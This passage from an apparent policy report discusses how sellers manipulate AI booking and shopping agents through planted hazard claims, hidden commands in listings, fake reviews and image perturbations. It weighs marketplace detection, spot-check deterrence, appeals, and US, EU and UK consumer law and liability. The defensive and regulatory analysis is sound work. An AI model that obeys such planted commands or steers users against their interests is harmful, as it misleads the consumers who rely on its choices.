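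Some honest sellers will find this rule hard to meet. A small firm may be right about a new hazard months before any regulator writes about it. The marketplace could let the firm keep the claim in its listing, label it unconfirmed, and pass the label on to agents.

### Checking listings

A program can check every listing for commands, though it will miss some, as the detectors in the travel tests did. It can also compare the text an agent receives with the text a person sees. The marketplace could search its own catalogue for claims that a product is free of a substance, and staff should review any term that only one seller uses.

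The agent ad works only when an agent searches the web, and Davidson and colleagues consider it too expensive to test every listing for such ads. They suggest spot checks, which would cost much less and might still deter sellers. A spot check could run an agent with its search tool on and compare its choices with and without the suspect sentence, as in the controlled tests described earlier. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 25% in how often the agent chooses the listing takes about 100 runs of each version. A large effect doesn't prove an offence, because a true statement about soundproof windows should also have a large effect for a user who wants quiet. A person still has to check whether the claim is true and relevant.

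Whether spot checks deter anyone depends on the odds. If a seller gains G from a month of manipulation, a fine or other penalty F outweighs the gain when

P(check) × P(caught, given a check) × F > G

Suppose the gain G is €3,000 and a check catches 70% of offenders. If the marketplace checks a random 2% of listings each month, the penalty F must exceed about €214,000, which no small hotel could pay. If it targets suspicious listings and so checks 30% of offenders, a penalty of about €14,300 is enough, and a few months' suspension could cost a seller that much. Suspicious signs could include a term that no other seller uses, or a sudden rise in orders from agents but not from people.

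### Appeals by wrongly accused sellers

A marketplace that removes listings automatically can punish more honest sellers than rule-breakers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sellers break the rule, and an automated check catches 70 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones. The marketplace then removes listings from 268 sellers, and 198 of them, or 74%, followed the rule.

The agent ad makes mistakes particularly likely. If a false story about a substance spreads, honest sellers may add "free from" to their listings because customers have started asking about it, and their wording would be the same as the attacker's. A rival could also plant pages or hidden commands that favour a competitor and then report that competitor. Paeng's tests with earbuds suggest that such a command can already harm the brand it praises, and a marketplace penalty would add to that harm.

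The marketplace should tell an accused seller which sentence caused the problem and what evidence it has. During an appeal, it could hide only that sentence from agents. It should not punish a seller for pages on other sites without evidence that the seller wrote or paid for them.

Google offers a partial model in its policy on sites that host third-party pages to exploit their own reputation. Google notifies the affected site, which can ask for reconsideration and then, if eligible, take the dispute to mediation. For sites in the European Economic Area, it commits to answer quickly and explain its reasons in more detail. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring most online platforms to explain decisions to remove or demote content, offer a free internal complaint process that does not rely on automation alone, and take part in good faith when a user turns to an out-of-court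 dispute body.

### United States: deception and fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC can consider the overall impression as well as the literal words, so a seller who plants a false warning and then advertises a true assurance would have difficulty defending the assurance separately from the warning.

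The FTC has a separate rule on fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024. Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A business also may not present a review site it controls as independent. The fake travel reviews in the earlier tests would plainly break this rule if a company posted them. A planted abstract about an invented substance is not a review, so the FTC would have to rely on the general ban.

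A business harmed by a competitor's false or misleading advertising can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law from 1946. This could help a hotel that loses bookings to a false hazard report, if it can find out who wrote the report.

### European Union: unfair practices and rankings

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers false information and also factually correct information that is likely to deceive the average consumer. The second category fits ads written to steer agents well. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is a trader posing as someone with no commercial interest, which would cover a seller's advertisement presented as independent research.

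Amendments that have applied since May 2022 forbid traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. They also require sites that present reviews as coming from real customers to take reasonable steps to check that they do. Online marketplaces must disclose the main parameters that determine their search rankings, and search services must clearly disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place.

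The directive's definition of ranking applies whatever technology a trader uses, so an AI service that shows a list of hotels could fall under the disclosure duties. It is less clear what a company should disclose when a language model chooses, because the developer can't state the parameters behind the choice the way a booking site can list price, distance and score. The developer could at least disclose what the behavioural tests described earlier find, such as that its agent favours the first result or gives heavy weight to a marketplace's badge.

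### United Kingdom: guidance written for AI agents

British regulators have published the most specific guidance. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

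In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to the Lyon booking, a company runs a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should be accurate and match the customer's criteria. An agent that recommends a noisy room to someone who asked for quiet would fall short of this, whether or not an outsider had misled it. The company should also disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

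*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper that the CMA published with the guidance, explains that legality depends on the effect on consumers' decisions, not on the novelty of the technology. An agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. However, the paper mainly covers agents that serve their own company's commercial aims, with much less on honest agents that a third party has deceived.

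The CMA (2026) published a statement on November 24, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK. The CMA expects companies that supply personal agents to explain the risks and to give users easy control over what the agent does on its own. It also expects the terms and conditions to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers.

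The CMA is also working with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On October 30, the forum published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, it wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of companies that launch these agents (DRCF, 2026).

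### Where legislators assumed a human reader

Under American, European and British consumer law, the legality of a practice depends largely on its likely effect on a reasonable or average consumer. When an agent makes the choice, the person who pays may never see the misleading content. For example, a user may see the agent's recommendation of a hotel but not the invented vote that led to it.

A court could treat the agent as a channel, so that a seller who deceives the agent has deceived the user. The British emphasis on effects favours this reading, and so does common sense when the agent repeats the false claim to the user. The reading is weaker when the agent gives no reason for its choice, or when the content would never fool a person, such as invisible changes to a photo that make an agent mistake a $50 watch for a Rolex. The seller could argue that an average consumer who looked at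 the picture would have understood it correctly. The reply is that the seller was relying on the consumer not to look.

Legislators could remove the doubt by stating that a practice is misleading if it is likely to mislead an AI system acting for a consumer and so change the consumer's purchase. They would not need to define a reasonable agent, because the test would still be the effect on the consumer. But they would have to protect sellers from agents' own mistakes, such as misreading an accurate listing.

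### Who may be liable

Consumer law applies most clearly to sellers. A seller who plants a false claim to win bookings has probably broken it in all three places. This is hard to prove, because a planted page need not name its author and the seller can hire a foreign marketing firm to write it.

Platforms have more protection. US law generally shields a website from liability for what others post on it. In the EU, a hosting site is generally not liable for illegal material until it knows about it, but it then has to act. A booking site that leaves a planted review up after receiving a detailed complaint is therefore in a weaker position there than one that never knew about it. Under either system, a platform may still be liable for its own conduct, such as displaying a misleading badge or not disclosing that a seller paid for its rank.

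The liability of the company behind the agent varies more. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who must answer for harm to consumers wide open. Two months earlier, British regulators had warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The CMA's comparison with an employee gives users a good argument in Britain, but an employer isn't automatically at fault when a skilled liar deceives a careful employee. Much may depend on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. A company will find that harder to claim if it knew a few sentences of instructions could greatly reduce one type of attack and didn't add them.

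AIhub notes that the European Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal for separate rules to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The think tank interface argues that responsibility should move from users to developers as agents become more autonomous and users have less control. It compares this with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison suits an agent that books a hotel without asking better than one that asks first. But a user who approves a payment without seeing why the agent chose the hotel also has little control, so a developer should not escape responsibility by adding a confirmation button.

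Users are unlikely to have broken any law, but they may bear the loss. A user who authorised the booking will usually have a valid contract with the hotel, at least until they can show that the hotel deceived them. EU law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but this right does not cover hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. The traveller in Lyon would have to rely on the free cancellation they originally asked for, and discover the tram line before the cancellation deadline.
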